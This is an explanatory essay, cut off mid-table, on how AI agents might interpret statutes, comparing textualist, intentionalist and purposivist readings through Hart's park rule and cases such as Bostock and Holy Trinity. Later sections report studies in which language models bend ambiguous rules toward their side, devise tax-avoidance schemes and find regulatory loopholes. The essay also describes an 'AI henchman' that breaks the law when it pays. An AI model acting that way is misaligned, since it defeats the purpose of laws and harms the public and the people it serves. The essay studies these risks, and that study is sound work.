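# Textualist, Intentionalist and Purposivist Reading of Statutes by AI Agents

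## Why does an AI agent that obeys the law need a theory of interpretation?

Statutory interpretation means deciding what an enacted law requires in a particular case. Judges do it when they settle disputes, and officials, lawyers and ordinary people do it when they ask whether something they want to do is legal. Legislatures write statutes in advance and in general words, so someone has to apply those words to facts the legislators may never have thought about. Lawyers disagree about how to do this. Some look to the words, some to what the legislators intended, and some to the law's purpose.

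An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as using websites and software, rather than only producing text. It acts on the instructions of a principal, the person or body it works for. An agent that books freight or files tax returns can do things that would be illegal if an employee did them. If its developer wants it to refuse such things, the agent has to work out which actions are illegal, which requires some way of reading statutes.

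### The law-following agent and the henchman

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for building agents that are loyal to their principals, but only within the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, so an agent told to "get the shipment there by noon" may not forge a customs form to do it. The paper also calls for legislatures to place legal duties directly on AI agents and, at least where the stakes are high, to require developers to design agents that obey those duties.

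The proposal focuses mainly on the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). It does not require perfect obedience to every law, and it would let an agent take some legal risk. On this view, the case for obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only for loyalty has neither reason to refuse.

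The paper calls such an agent an "AI henchman". A henchman treats the law as a risk to manage on its principal's behalf. It may obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he would lose his cargo in a traffic stop, but it breaks the law when doing so is advantageous, all things considered. The paper compares this attitude to that of the "bad man" described by Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who suggested in 1897 that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it like a man who cares only about the consequences. It contrasts this with what the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds a practical reason why it matters: threats of punishment may not deter AI agents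 at all, since their motivations may differ markedly from those of people and companies.

A henchman needs little legal theory, because it only has to know who is watching, how likely a penalty is and how severe it would be. A judge's view of the statute matters to it only as one factor in that calculation. A law-following agent needs a theory of interpretation because it has to know what the statute forbids, even when nobody is watching.

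### Why it cannot simply follow the words

Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined that programmers would translate a small number of rules into code before a system went into use. *Law-Following AI* rejects that picture as out of date. Language models can read statutes as legislatures write them, look up case law, and consult a lawyer when a question is hard. This opens the whole body of law to the agent, but it also brings in the uncertainty of ordinary language. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) hold that rules in natural language invariably create ambiguity.

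The standard example of the problem is still the one Hart gave in a Harvard lecture, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He answered that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of standard cases, about which nobody has any doubt, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable ones. The word alone does not settle whether the rule covers the debatable cases.

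Even if the law were written as code, the programmer would have to interpret it, once, for every future case. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024) show how that might go wrong. Suppose every past case under a rule banning vehicles from the park involved a four-wheeled thing used on land that could carry a person. A test based on those features would ban wheelchairs and allow helicopters to land in the park. The notes use the example to explain an old complaint about judges who apply rules mechanically, but a programmer in a hurry could easily write the same test, and a machine would then apply it every time.

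A general instruction to obey the law doesn't help much either. According to *Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's published rules for its models include an instruction to comply with applicable laws. That gives an agent a reason to find out whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but no method for doing so.

One could leave each case to the agent's own judgement. The authors see two dangers in that. An agent reasoning from first principles might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions about the law and act on them, which would unsettle the legal order. And somebody has to be able to tell an agent that is making an honest effort to follow a reasonable reading from one that is rationalising what its principal wanted anyway. That second worry seems to be the stronger reason for wanting an explicit theory. Without one, an auditor who looks at a doubtful decision has nothing to compare it with. (The authors also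 discuss the predictive approach, on which the agent follows its forecast of what a court would decide.)

### Three theories in one park

Textualism is the theory that a statute means what its words, read in context, conveyed to a reasonable reader when it was enacted. Textualists look for this ordinary meaning and give no weight to what the legislators privately hoped to achieve.

Intentionalism is the theory that a statute means what the legislature that enacted it intended. The words are usually the best evidence of that intention, but an intentionalist also consults the legislative history (committee reports, debates and earlier drafts). If that history shows that the words misstate what the legislature intended, the intentionalist follows the intention.

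Purposivism is the theory that a statute should be read to carry out the aim it was enacted to serve. A purposivist asks what problem the law was enacted to solve and which reading best deals with that problem in the case at hand, even if no legislator imagined such a case.

Suppose a town council passed Hart's rule, "No vehicles in the park", in 1958 after a car hit a child on a footpath. The council's minutes record complaints about speed and noise. The rule has no exceptions or definitions. Today three AI agents have to apply it: one dispatches ambulances, one organises a memorial for a veterans' association, and one plans routes for a grocery company's delivery robots. The table gives their answers, with an ordinary car for comparison.

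| What enters the park | Textualism | Intentionalism | Purposivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family car taking a short cut | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An ambulance answering a call | Forbidden, unless another law makes an exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| An army truck on a pedestal | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A delivery robot | Disputed | No clear answer | Depends on how one states the purpose |

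All three theories agree about the car, and many of an agent's decisions will be as easy. No serious theory of interpretation makes theft or fraud legal. The theories first disagree about the ambulance, which everyone would call a vehicle. A textualist agent would have to look elsewhere in the law for permission, perhaps in a traffic code that exempts emergency services or in a general defence of necessity. If it found none, it would send the crew round by the road while the patient waited. The other two theories let the ambulance in, since the council was trying to protect people in the park and surely did not want them to die there.

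Intentionalism and purposivism can also disagree. Suppose the minutes show that one councillor proposed an exception for ambulances and the others voted it down because they thought the gates were close enough to every path. An intentionalist has to keep the ambulance out, but a purposivist can still argue that the rule was meant to protect people and that the council misjudged what this would require.

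The truck example comes from Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor who answered Hart in the same year. Some local patriots want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is in working order and fits the standard meaning of "vehicle", yet the case is clearly not easy. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and fidelity to law*, concluded that Hart had started in the wrong place. He argued that readers of a law look for the objective of the whole provision rather than the standard meaning of single words in it. Judged by the council's objective, the truck is simply allowed, because on a pedestal it runs nobody over and makes no noise.

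Fuller's example of a truck mounted on a pedestal in a park is a problem for a reader who takes words one at a time. It is less of a problem for textualism as its defenders state it, because they read words in context. A reasonable person who saw "No vehicles in the park" on a sign at the gate might well take it to be about driving. Another might say that a truck is a vehicle, that the pedestal is in the park, and that the council can make an exception if it wants one. Both readings are textualist, so a developer who tells an agent to "be a textualist" has not yet told it whether to order a crane to install the truck.

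All three theories are hard to apply to the robot. Suppose it is knee-high, has six wheels, carries groceries and moves at walking pace. It is a vehicle if the word covers anything that carries people or goods, but not if a vehicle must have four wheels and room for a person. Competent readers in 1958 had never seen such a robot, so a textualist has to stretch the word's ordinary meaning at the time of enactment to cover it. The council had no intention about delivery robots either, and an intentionalist can only guess what its members would have said if asked. Purposivism at least gives the agent an aim to reason from, but the result depends on how the agent describes that aim, and the minutes support two descriptions. The robot may pass if the rule exists to keep fast, heavy machines away from children, but it should go round if the rule exists to give people a quiet place away from traffic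 and business.

An agent can err here by breaking the law or by committing a wrongful refusal, which means refusing to take a lawful action. The ambulance example shows that a wrongful refusal is not always the cautious choice.

### Two jobs the law can do for an agent

So far the law has served as a limit that the agent may not cross, whatever its principal wants or the agent itself thinks best. This is law as constraint. *Law-Following AI* calls it a side-constraint, meaning that the agent pursues its principal's interests freely within the law but does not break the law to advance them. Suppose the grocery company tells its agent to send a full-sized van through the park because the road is jammed. The agent refuses and takes the road, however much time the park would save.

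An agent can also use law as evidence of what lawmakers and the public value, and weigh it with other information. Suppose an agent is helping to plan a street market in a different town, where no rule keeps vehicles out of the park, so the traders may lawfully drive their vans across the grass. The agent finds that most of the neighbouring towns ban vehicles from their parks, takes this as a sign that people in the area want parks to be quiet and safe for children, and suggests unloading at the gate. If one trader cannot walk far, the agent weighs that too, and may advise letting her drive in.

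Both uses have support in the literature. Kolt and colleagues describe legal rules as society's best attempt to turn diverse views into concrete directives, which is roughly why one might treat them as evidence. They also want legal compliance to be a lower bound on an AI system's behaviour. A theory of interpretation that suits one use may not suit the other. The first agent needs a definite answer, because the van either may enter the park or may not, while the market planner can learn something even from a rule with vague boundaries.

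### A choice nobody has made yet

In August 2025 more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. In the report on the meeting, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist. They do not include intentionalism as an option, and they do not answer the question.

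The question arises in a passage about the risks of automated compliance. People chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and enforcing a rule that officials usually ignore may have effects its makers never wanted. Officials often soften a clumsy rule. A park keeper lets an ambulance in despite a ban on vehicles, a police officer overlooks a violation, or a prosecutor drops a case. An agent that refuses every time removes this leniency, so much more depends on whether it interpreted the rule sensibly. O'Keefe and colleagues add that law-following means being comfortable with such interpretive choices being carried out automatically on a large scale. If one judge misreads the park rule, the mistake affects one town and a higher court can correct it. A misreading built into a widely used agent would affect every town with a similar rule at once.

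Kolt and colleagues give a table of design decisions for anyone who wants an AI system to comply with the law. The developer has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law the system should follow, which interpretive method it should use, how strong an assurance of compliance to demand and how to enforce compliance. The table divides the interpretive methods into two groups. The first contains textualism, originalism (reading a text as people understood it at its adoption) and formalism (deriving answers from legal rules by logic), and the second contains purposivism and intentionalism. Kolt and colleagues deliberately take no side between theories of law. They also list as an open problem how to get AI systems to obey both the letter and the spirit of the law, since a system might learn to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

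Their grouping works for the truck, and for the ambulance as long as the minutes don't mention it. Once the minutes show that the council refused the exception, purposivism and intentionalism lead the dispatcher to opposite decisions, and a developer who had specified only the second group would not know which of the two theories the agent would follow.

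## How would an agent read a statute by its plain meaning, and what can go wrong?

A developer who chooses textualism can take the method from *Reading Law* (2012), by United States Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and law dictionary editor Bryan Garner. They list 57 canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts, and reject thirteen ideas that they think lead judges astray. They call their approach "pure textualism", and Goldsworthy's *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* quotes their summary that interpretation "begins and ends with what the text says and fairly implies". They were writing for judges, who hear both sides of a dispute before they decide, whereas an agent usually has to interpret the statute alone before it acts.

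### The steps, with a robot at the gate

Suppose a second town wrote a more detailed park bylaw in 1958. Section 1 defines "vehicle" as "a motor car, lorry, motorcycle or other conveyance". Section 2 bans vehicles from the park and sets a fine. Section 3 allows prams and wheelchairs on the footpaths. The grocery company's agent is planning to send one of the company's delivery robots across the park.

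The agent starts with the words the council enacted, including any definitions. Scalia and Garner want readers to follow definition sections carefully, so the agent has to ask whether the robot is a "conveyance", regardless of what people would call it in conversation.

The agent then looks for the ordinary meaning of "conveyance" in 1958, unless the context shows that the council used the word in a technical sense. Dictionaries and newspapers from the period are evidence, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can also identify ordinary meaning. The word keeps its 1958 meaning but can cover things invented later. If it meant anything that carried people or goods, it includes a robot carrying groceries.

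Next the agent reads the word against the rest of the bylaw. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006), John Manning, a textualist law professor, separates semantic context (evidence about how a reasonable person uses words) from policy context (evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems). Textualists give priority to semantic context. Section 3 is semantic context because it shows how broadly the council used "conveyance". A pram would not need special permission if the ban covered only road traffic. The danger that a robot poses to toddlers is policy context.

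If doubt remains, the agent turns to the canons. At least four of them bear on the robot.

| Canon | How it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplusage: give every provision some effect | Section 3 does nothing unless "conveyance" includes small, slow things | Forbidden |
| Negative implication: naming some things excludes others | Section 3 names prams and wheelchairs but not robots | Forbidden |
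| *Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"): a general word after a list covers only similar things | The list names motor vehicles that people drive on roads | Allowed |
| Lenity: resolve ambiguity in a penal law in the defendant's favour | Section 2 sets a fine | Allowed |

The robot should probably stay out, because section 3 removes most of the ambiguity that lenity requires, though a competent lawyer could fairly easily argue the opposite. It is also doubtful whether an agent should use lenity at all. Courts use it to protect people from punishment under unclear laws, but an agent that applies it before acting gives itself permission whenever it is unsure.

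Some other canons matter more to an agent than to a judge. Under one, a statute that penalises an act makes it unlawful, so the agent may not choose to break the law and accept the fine, as a henchman would. Under another, disuse does not repeal a law, so the agent must still obey a forgotten bylaw. Under a third, readers should follow the settled interpretation of the jurisdiction's highest court, so even a textualist agent has to read cases.

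The exception for absurd results is narrow. *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction* (Scalia and Garner, 2015) allows a judge to disregard a provision, or to correct it where the correction is textually simple, only if the result would otherwise be one "that no reasonable person could approve". For example, a bylaw that orders owners to keep dogs off the lead beside the playground plainly contains a mistake, and changing "off" to "on" fixes it. The exception does not obviously let the ambulance in, because a reasonable person could approve a flat ban in a small park with a gate near every path.

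*King v. Burwell* (2015) raised the question of how far judges should go to correct a possible mistake in a statute. The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State", but most states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges. Selby's *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains* cites a newspaper report in which people who had worked on the law called those words a mistake. The Supreme Court preserved the credits everywhere, reasoning largely from the structure and aims of the Act. Scalia dissented because he thought the words were clear and that only Congress could fix them. An agent that used his method to process the credits would have denied them to buyers in most of the country.

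Finally, the agent ignores the council's minutes. Scalia and Garner's thirteen falsities include the idea that committee reports and floor speeches are worthwhile aids. They accept that a preamble or purpose clause may count as evidence of meaning, and when the words permit two readings, they favour the one that furthers the document's purpose. ABA Journal's *Scalia and Garner Release 567-Page Tome on Textualism* quotes a passage in which they reject speculation about the drafters' "extratextually derived purposes". If the bylaw opened with "To keep children safe from traffic", the agent could use those words, but not a councillor's speech to the same effect.

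### Neither literal nor narrow

Textualists look for a statute's "plain meaning", which Selby defines as what a skilled and reasonable user of words would take from the language. Selby distinguishes this from "plain text", the language cut off from its context. People often mistake textualism for literalism, which gives words any meaning they can bear in isolation.

*Smith v. United States* (1993) shows the difference between what a word can mean and what it ordinarily means. A federal law added prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime, and John Smith had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. The majority upheld the longer sentence because trading a gun is one way of using it. Justice Scalia dissented, writing that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's walking stick on display in the hall.

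Textualism does not require reading statutes narrowly. *Reading Law*, a book by two textualists, devotes a whole chapter to rejecting strict construction, as the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook notes in its foreword. In his view, the legislature chooses whether a statute applies narrowly or broadly. An agent whose developer told it to read every prohibition narrowly would be following the developer's policy, and it would break some laws as a result. An agent that read every prohibition as broadly as the words allow would wrongly refuse a great many requests.

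### *Bostock*: one text, two textualist answers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise discriminate against anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Clayton County, Georgia, dismissed Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) and two companion cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the statute forbids dismissing someone for being gay or transgender.

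Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, held that it does. He assumed that in 1964 "sex" meant only biologically male or female. He read "because of" in its usual legal sense of but-for causation, in which one thing happens because of another if it would not have happened without it. He stressed that the statute protects each "individual", so treating men and women equally badly as groups does not excuse an employer. He then tested for causation by changing one fact at a time, comparing two employees who are both attracted to men and differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer dismisses the man for that attraction but keeps the woman, it would have kept him had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. Gorsuch conceded that few people in 1964 would have expected this result, but held that clear words prevail over expectations.

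Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, dissented on textualist grounds. He argued that hardly any ordinary Americans in 1964 would have read the whole phrase about discrimination because of sex and thought of sexual orientation. He added that an employer could turn away all gay applicants without learning whether any of them was a man or a woman. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting separately, accused the majority of literalism. He wrote that a ban on vehicles in the park literally covers a baby stroller, but no good judge would apply it to one.

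The justices disagreed on one step, which was how to work out the meaning of the phrase. Gorsuch built it from the meanings of the parts, while the dissenters asked how people used the phrase as a whole. Neither side openly relied on its policy preferences, and neither needed legislative history to reach its result. Suppose that in 2019 an employer in a state whose own laws didn't protect gay applicants told a recruiting agent to drop them. An agent that applied textualism conscientiously could have either obeyed or refused. The Court's decision settled that question in 2020. For statutes that no court has yet interpreted, a developer would have to tell the agent which of the two methods to use, and textualists disagree about which is right.

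### Why build an agent this way?

Textualists' main argument is that only the text became law. Easterbrook points out that what legislators say is never put to a vote in both chambers and signed by the chief executive, as a statute is. That gives an agent whose job is to obey the law a good reason not to obey a speech instead, but a weaker reason to refuse to look at the speech. No legislature enacted the dictionary or most of the canons either, and textualists use both as evidence of what the words meant. Even a sympathetic review, Law & Liberty's *Scalia's Reading Law Reflects the Rise of Formalism*, criticizes the book for giving no adequate criteria for deciding which canons are valid.

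A related claim is that people can know a textual rule in advance. *What Is Textualism?* (Nelson, 2005) gives this some support, arguing that when the meaning is unclear, textualists are more likely than intentionalists to settle on a reading that works like a firm rule. Firm rules help a company know what its agent will refuse, and they help strangers who deal with the agent. But textualists hold words to their meaning at enactment, while the public knows today's language, so a shopkeeper who reads an old bylaw in its present-day sense may get it wrong. *Bostock* also counts against the claim, since by Gorsuch's own account the Court's reading of Title VII would have surprised most people for half a century.

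The claim about auditing matters more for agents than for judges. Easterbrook accepts that rules leave room for discretion. He writes that interpretation cannot be "carried out algorithmically by an expert system on a computer", which was a fair remark in 2012, when such systems ran on hand-written rules. He argues that rules make it easier to expose a judge who bends them. An auditor could likewise check an agent's log for the definition it used, the dictionary it cited and the canons it applied. But a tidy log may prove little. Eskridge's review of *Reading Law*, *The New Textualism and Normative Canons*, finds that a difficult case brings in as many as twelve to fifteen valid canons that support different results, which leaves judges free to pick. In the robot example, the same problem appeared with only four. A language model can write a fluent opinion for either side in seconds, so an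 auditor should focus more on why the agent chose certain canons and left out others than on whether the canons in the log are genuine.

Textualism could also help keep the developer's values out of the agent's decisions. *Law-Following AI* argues for constraining agents by law rather than by the developer's own ethics, partly because AI developers are a very small part of the population and a legislature has a better claim to speak for the rest. Textualism partly does this, since the agent never asks whether a result would be good. The developer's values can still enter when the agent ranks conflicting canons or decides what "no reasonable person could approve", but they have less room than under a general licence to do what seems best, and a developer can publish its choices on these points. The gain is real, but it seems to me too small to settle whether agents should read statutes this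 way.

### The agent that looks for gaps

The main objection to a textualist agent is that it may exploit gaps in the law while obeying it. A law-following agent, unlike one willing to break the law, has to find a lawful route to its goal, which gives it a strong incentive to search for gaps. *Law-Following AI* includes this problem in its research agenda, noting that agents may find gaps that lawmakers would want to close and exploit them before they are closed. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find hacks that people could not even recognise. Threats of punishment do little to prevent this, because exploiting a gap breaks no law. Textualism appears to make the problem worse, since one of its canons is that a case the text does not cover should be treated as not covered.

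Experiments support part of this worry. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to minimise a client's tax under rules with ambiguous grammar. In one rule, a client who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity" pays a different rate from everyone else. An unmarried donor in New York falls under the rule if "lives in Texas and is married" is a single condition, but not if the rule covers only people who live in Texas. The experimenters then swapped the two rates. A model that read the grammar consistently would get the client the lower rate in only one version, while a model looking for loopholes would change its reading to get the lower rate in both.

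The larger models did shift towards the more advantageous reading, though even the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far short of doing so every time. Most of them also predicted that the government would want the client to pay less, so the tax test does not show that they went against a purpose they had recognised. A card game with the same grammar gives clearer evidence, because the large models correctly predicted what their opponent wanted and still tended to choose the reading that earned them more points. These models are now old, and the rules were simpler than real statutes.

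A textualist would condemn an agent for letting its principal's interest decide how it reads a statute. The best reading is the same whoever profits from it, so the agent should find that reading before considering what its principal stands to gain or lose. An auditor could test for this bias by giving the agent the same statute twice, with its principal's interest reversed the second time, and checking whether its reading changes.

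A true gap is harder, because there the agent may have read the text correctly. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, gave two models the legal materials, background facts and goals behind 36 known American tax schemes and asked them to devise strategies. A tax expert gave top marks to 11 of the 36 from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of positions in which one gains what the other loses:

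1. The taxpayer holds the largest share of a common trust fund, which enters into a straddle. The fund disposes of the losing half and passes most of the tax loss to the taxpayer.
2. Other participants put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share.
3. The fund disposes of the winning half later in the same tax year, and most of the taxable gain goes to the others.

Because both halves fall in the same tax year, the plan avoids the limits Congress placed on straddles in section 1092 of the tax code.

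Blair-Stanek and colleagues also separate a "viable" legal analysis, which has enough support that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, from a "correct" one, which would win in court. Many real tax schemes are viable but not correct. When the experimenters altered each scheme so that it could not work, Claude 4 still judged 20 of the 36 viable, though none correct. The experimenters had revised the altered schemes until the reasoning models stopped calling any of them correct, so the zero is weaker evidence of Claude 4's accuracy than it seems. An agent that acts on any reading it judges viable will therefore try to use loopholes that do not exist.

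A model can find loopholes without being asked to. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or other institutions closed known loopholes in them. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for plans whose simulated outcomes scored well. Each time the model found an exploit, the system added a rule against it. The model's plans matched about 61% of the historical fixes. In the airline case, a single plan matched nine of the ten fixes. It combined hidden-city tickets, where the traveller gets off at the stopover, with hand luggage only and no frequent-flyer number.

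Sampling many plans from the same model without any training already matched about 54%, so training added less than the headline figure suggests. The loopholes were also public, and the model may have seen them in its training data. The trained model did no better overall than simpler search methods on invented regulations. Still, raising the penalties in the scoring up to twentyfold barely reduced the share of loopholes it found. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the exploits, so a developer who relied on this self-criticism would miss most of them.

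### Can legislatures close the gaps?

Textualists reply that if a legislature dislikes avoidance, it can enact a rule against it, and a textualist agent will obey that rule like any other. The United States did this for income tax in 2010. Under 26 U.S.C. 7701(o), where the "economic substance doctrine" is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. A taxpayer who fails either condition loses the tax benefit and may owe a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

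The straddle would very likely fail both conditions. Its halves cancel out, so apart from tax the taxpayer ends up roughly where they began, and the plan has no evident aim except the deduction. The expert in the experiment graded the plan against the legal materials supplied with the prompt, not the whole tax code. A textualist agent has to read the whole code, and it would find a reason to refuse there without any theory of what Congress had hoped for. So the reply works in this case, which shows that some apparent failures of textualism come from not reading enough of the law.

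It applies less widely outside income tax. Other fields have anti-avoidance rules, but they tend to be specific. For example, banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime to split up deposits to escape the report. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the European Union's AI Act, notes that some readers see parts of the Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by moving elsewhere. Many statutes, including the park bylaw, have no anti-avoidance rule.

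Even the tax rule leaves questions that its text does not settle. Congress directed courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if section 7701(o) had never existed, so the agent must go back to decades of case law, where judges often asked whether Congress had meant to allow the benefit. The condition about purpose is also a problem because an agent that designs a transaction can supply a business reason for it, or add just enough real profit to make it look meaningful. Liu and colleagues similarly found that over long training runs, later plans often kept the old exploit while fitting the wording of the new rules, because many of those rules had banned the exploit's visible form but not its mechanism.

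Legislatures could use the same tools to find gaps first, though they would still have to pass laws to close them. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes simulated taxpayers that search a formal model of tax law for profitable plans. The best plans relied on two Dutch provisions about low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. In the drug-patent case that Liu and colleagues studied, the model's exploits pointed first to a fix that Congress had already enacted in 2003, and later to curbs on "product hopping", where a company switches patients to a slightly altered drug to hold off generic rivals. Congress already had bills against product hopping before it but had not passed them by 2026.

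A legislature could instead enact one general rule against using any statute in a way that defeats its purpose. A textualist agent would have to obey that rule, so it would have to work out the purpose of every statute it read. This would narrow the gaps, but it would also reduce the advance notice and ease of auditing that made textualism attractive to the developer.

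## Can an agent find out what the legislature intended?

An intentionalist agent, unlike a textualist one, reads the council's minutes to learn what the council wanted its ban on vehicles in the park to do. It soon has to decide whose wishes count, because people use "legislative intent" to mean several different things.

### Whose intention?

Each councillor had something in mind when voting in 1958. One may have wanted to stop boys racing motorcycles, and another to repay a colleague's favour. The council as a body adopted the words "No vehicles in the park" and, in one version of the story, voted down an exception for ambulances. An agent might also ask what the council would have decided about a case nobody foresaw, such as the delivery robot. The minutes record the votes well but the motives only patchily.

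Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge, turned the hypothetical question into a method called imaginative reconstruction. In *Statutory Interpretation*, Posner (1983) attacked the canons of construction as empty and ended by proposing his own way to read statutes. Manning (2007), in *Statutory Pragmatism and Constitutional Structure*, summarises the reasoning behind the method. Congress is busy and makes mistakes, so its words will not always capture its purposes, and a court should work out what Congress would have wanted in the circumstances of the case.

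An agent trying this on the robot would imagine describing it to the 1958 council, but the answer depends on how the agent frames the question. Wang Yunqing's *制定法解释中的想象性重构*, a Chinese article on Posner's method, separates three levels at which a reader can reconstruct an intention. The agent can ask how the council would have applied the rule to this robot, what it meant by "vehicle", or what it was trying to achieve. Wang also warns that the reader has to rebuild historical conditions and choose between values. A 1958 councillor might find the robot alarming at first but not after a year of stepping round robots on the pavement, and the minutes don't show which reaction the agent should assume.

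Wang concludes that the method is really an evaluative way of filling gaps. According to Manning, Posner himself later defended flexible readings on openly pragmatic grounds. The danger is that an agent will imagine a council that agrees with its principal. A grocery company's agent, for example, has an obvious reason to imagine councillors who favoured cheap deliveries.

### How the search would go

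The agent has better evidence when the legislature did consider the question. It would collect the whole record, put it in date order and work out which documents the members had before they voted. It would then weigh each document by who wrote it and who had a chance to object. American lawyers usually rank the sources roughly like this:

| Source | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
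| Earlier drafts and votes on amendments | The chamber itself acted on them | Members vote the same way for different reasons |
| Committee reports | The members who worked on the bill issue them before the vote | Staff write much of the text, and few members read all of it |
| A sponsor's explanation in debate | Colleagues may rely on it when they vote | The sponsor may claim more than the majority agreed to |
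| Speeches by other members | They show what people said openly at the time | Opponents exaggerate what a bill would do |
| Statements after enactment | Very little | The speaker may be trying to win a current dispute |

Comparing drafts is often the most useful step. If the first draft of the park rule banned "motor vehicles" and the final version banned "vehicles", the council probably wanted a wider ban. But a clerk may have cut the word for brevity, so the agent should look for a recorded reason before it relies on the change. It should also check whether the members voted on the amendment separately or accepted it as part of a package.

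### The rector from England

The classic American case on this kind of evidence began in September 1887, when the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York hired E. Walpole Warren, who lived in England, as its rector. An act of 1885 made it unlawful to help any foreigner migrate under a contract, made in advance, "to perform labor or service of any kind in the United States". The federal government sued the church for the penalty and won in the lower court, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1892.

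Justice David Brewer, who wrote the opinion in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, conceded most of the textual argument. He accepted that a rector performs a service for pay and that Congress had added "of any kind" as if to prevent a narrow reading. He also accepted that section 5 of the act made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not for clergy. He still could not believe that Congress had meant to penalise the church. He wrote that conduct could be "within the letter of the statute" and yet outside the statute because its makers had not intended to cover it. He cited an old ruling that a law against breaking out of prison does not apply to a prisoner who flees a fire.

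Brewer then looked for evidence of what Congress did intend. The act's title mentioned only "labor", which he thought nobody would apply to preaching. Petitions and testimony to the committees had complained about employers who shipped in cheap unskilled workers, but not about a surplus of foreign ministers. His most striking evidence came from the Senate committee that handled the bill, which wrote that it would have preferred "manual labor" and "manual service" to the broader words. It left the broader words alone because it wanted the bill to pass in that session and believed that readers would take them to cover only manual work anyway.

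Suppose the church had asked an AI agent to book Warren's passage. A textualist agent would very probably have refused, while an intentionalist agent that trusted the committee would have bought the ticket.

Lawyers still argue about whether the committee's remark supports Brewer. The remark shows that some senators noticed that the words were too broad and chose not to change them. Members who wanted a broad ban could vote for those words as written, and the House of Representatives never voted on a Senate committee's prediction about how people would read them. The exceptions also weaken Brewer's view that the act covered only manual labour, because Congress would then have had no need to exempt lecturers, who do not work with their hands.

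The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule pointed out in 1998 that the bill passed in the session after the one the committee was worried about, when the Senate had time to insert "manual" but did not. Carol Chomsky, another legal scholar, reexamined the same history in 2000 and defended the Court's result. An agent that stopped reading at the committee report would have missed this argument.

The last part of the opinion has little to do with the act. Brewer quoted colonial charters and the Mayflower Compact to show that Americans are a religious people, and argued that nobody should therefore attribute a purpose hostile to religion to any American legislature. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* treats his remark that the United States is a "Christian nation" as what is notable about the case. If Congress had really limited the act to manual labour,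 it would not have covered a foreign engineer or a rector, and Brewer would not have needed the charters, which are evidence of what he thought a legislature ought to want.

The case is still commonly criticized and commonly taught. National Review, a conservative American magazine, labels its rule a canon of "nontextualism", and *Statutory Law* (Johnson, 2025), a casebook for law students, refers to the case in three chapters. The record makes it likely that few members of Congress wanted to fine a church for hiring a rector, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress decided to leave rectors out of the statute.

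### A "they" or an "it"?

Some critics think no legislature has an intention to find. Max Radin, an American law professor, argued in *Statutory Interpretation* (1930) that two or three people draft a bill and that members of the majority often understand it differently. He thought it extremely unlikely that several hundred legislators would all picture the same cases when they voted for a general word.

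The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle added an argument from the theory of voting in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). Even if every member has clear preferences, the majority may not have any consistent preference. Suppose the park council has three members:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Flat ban | Ban with an ambulance exception | No ban |
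| Boyd | Ban with an ambulance exception | No ban | Flat ban |
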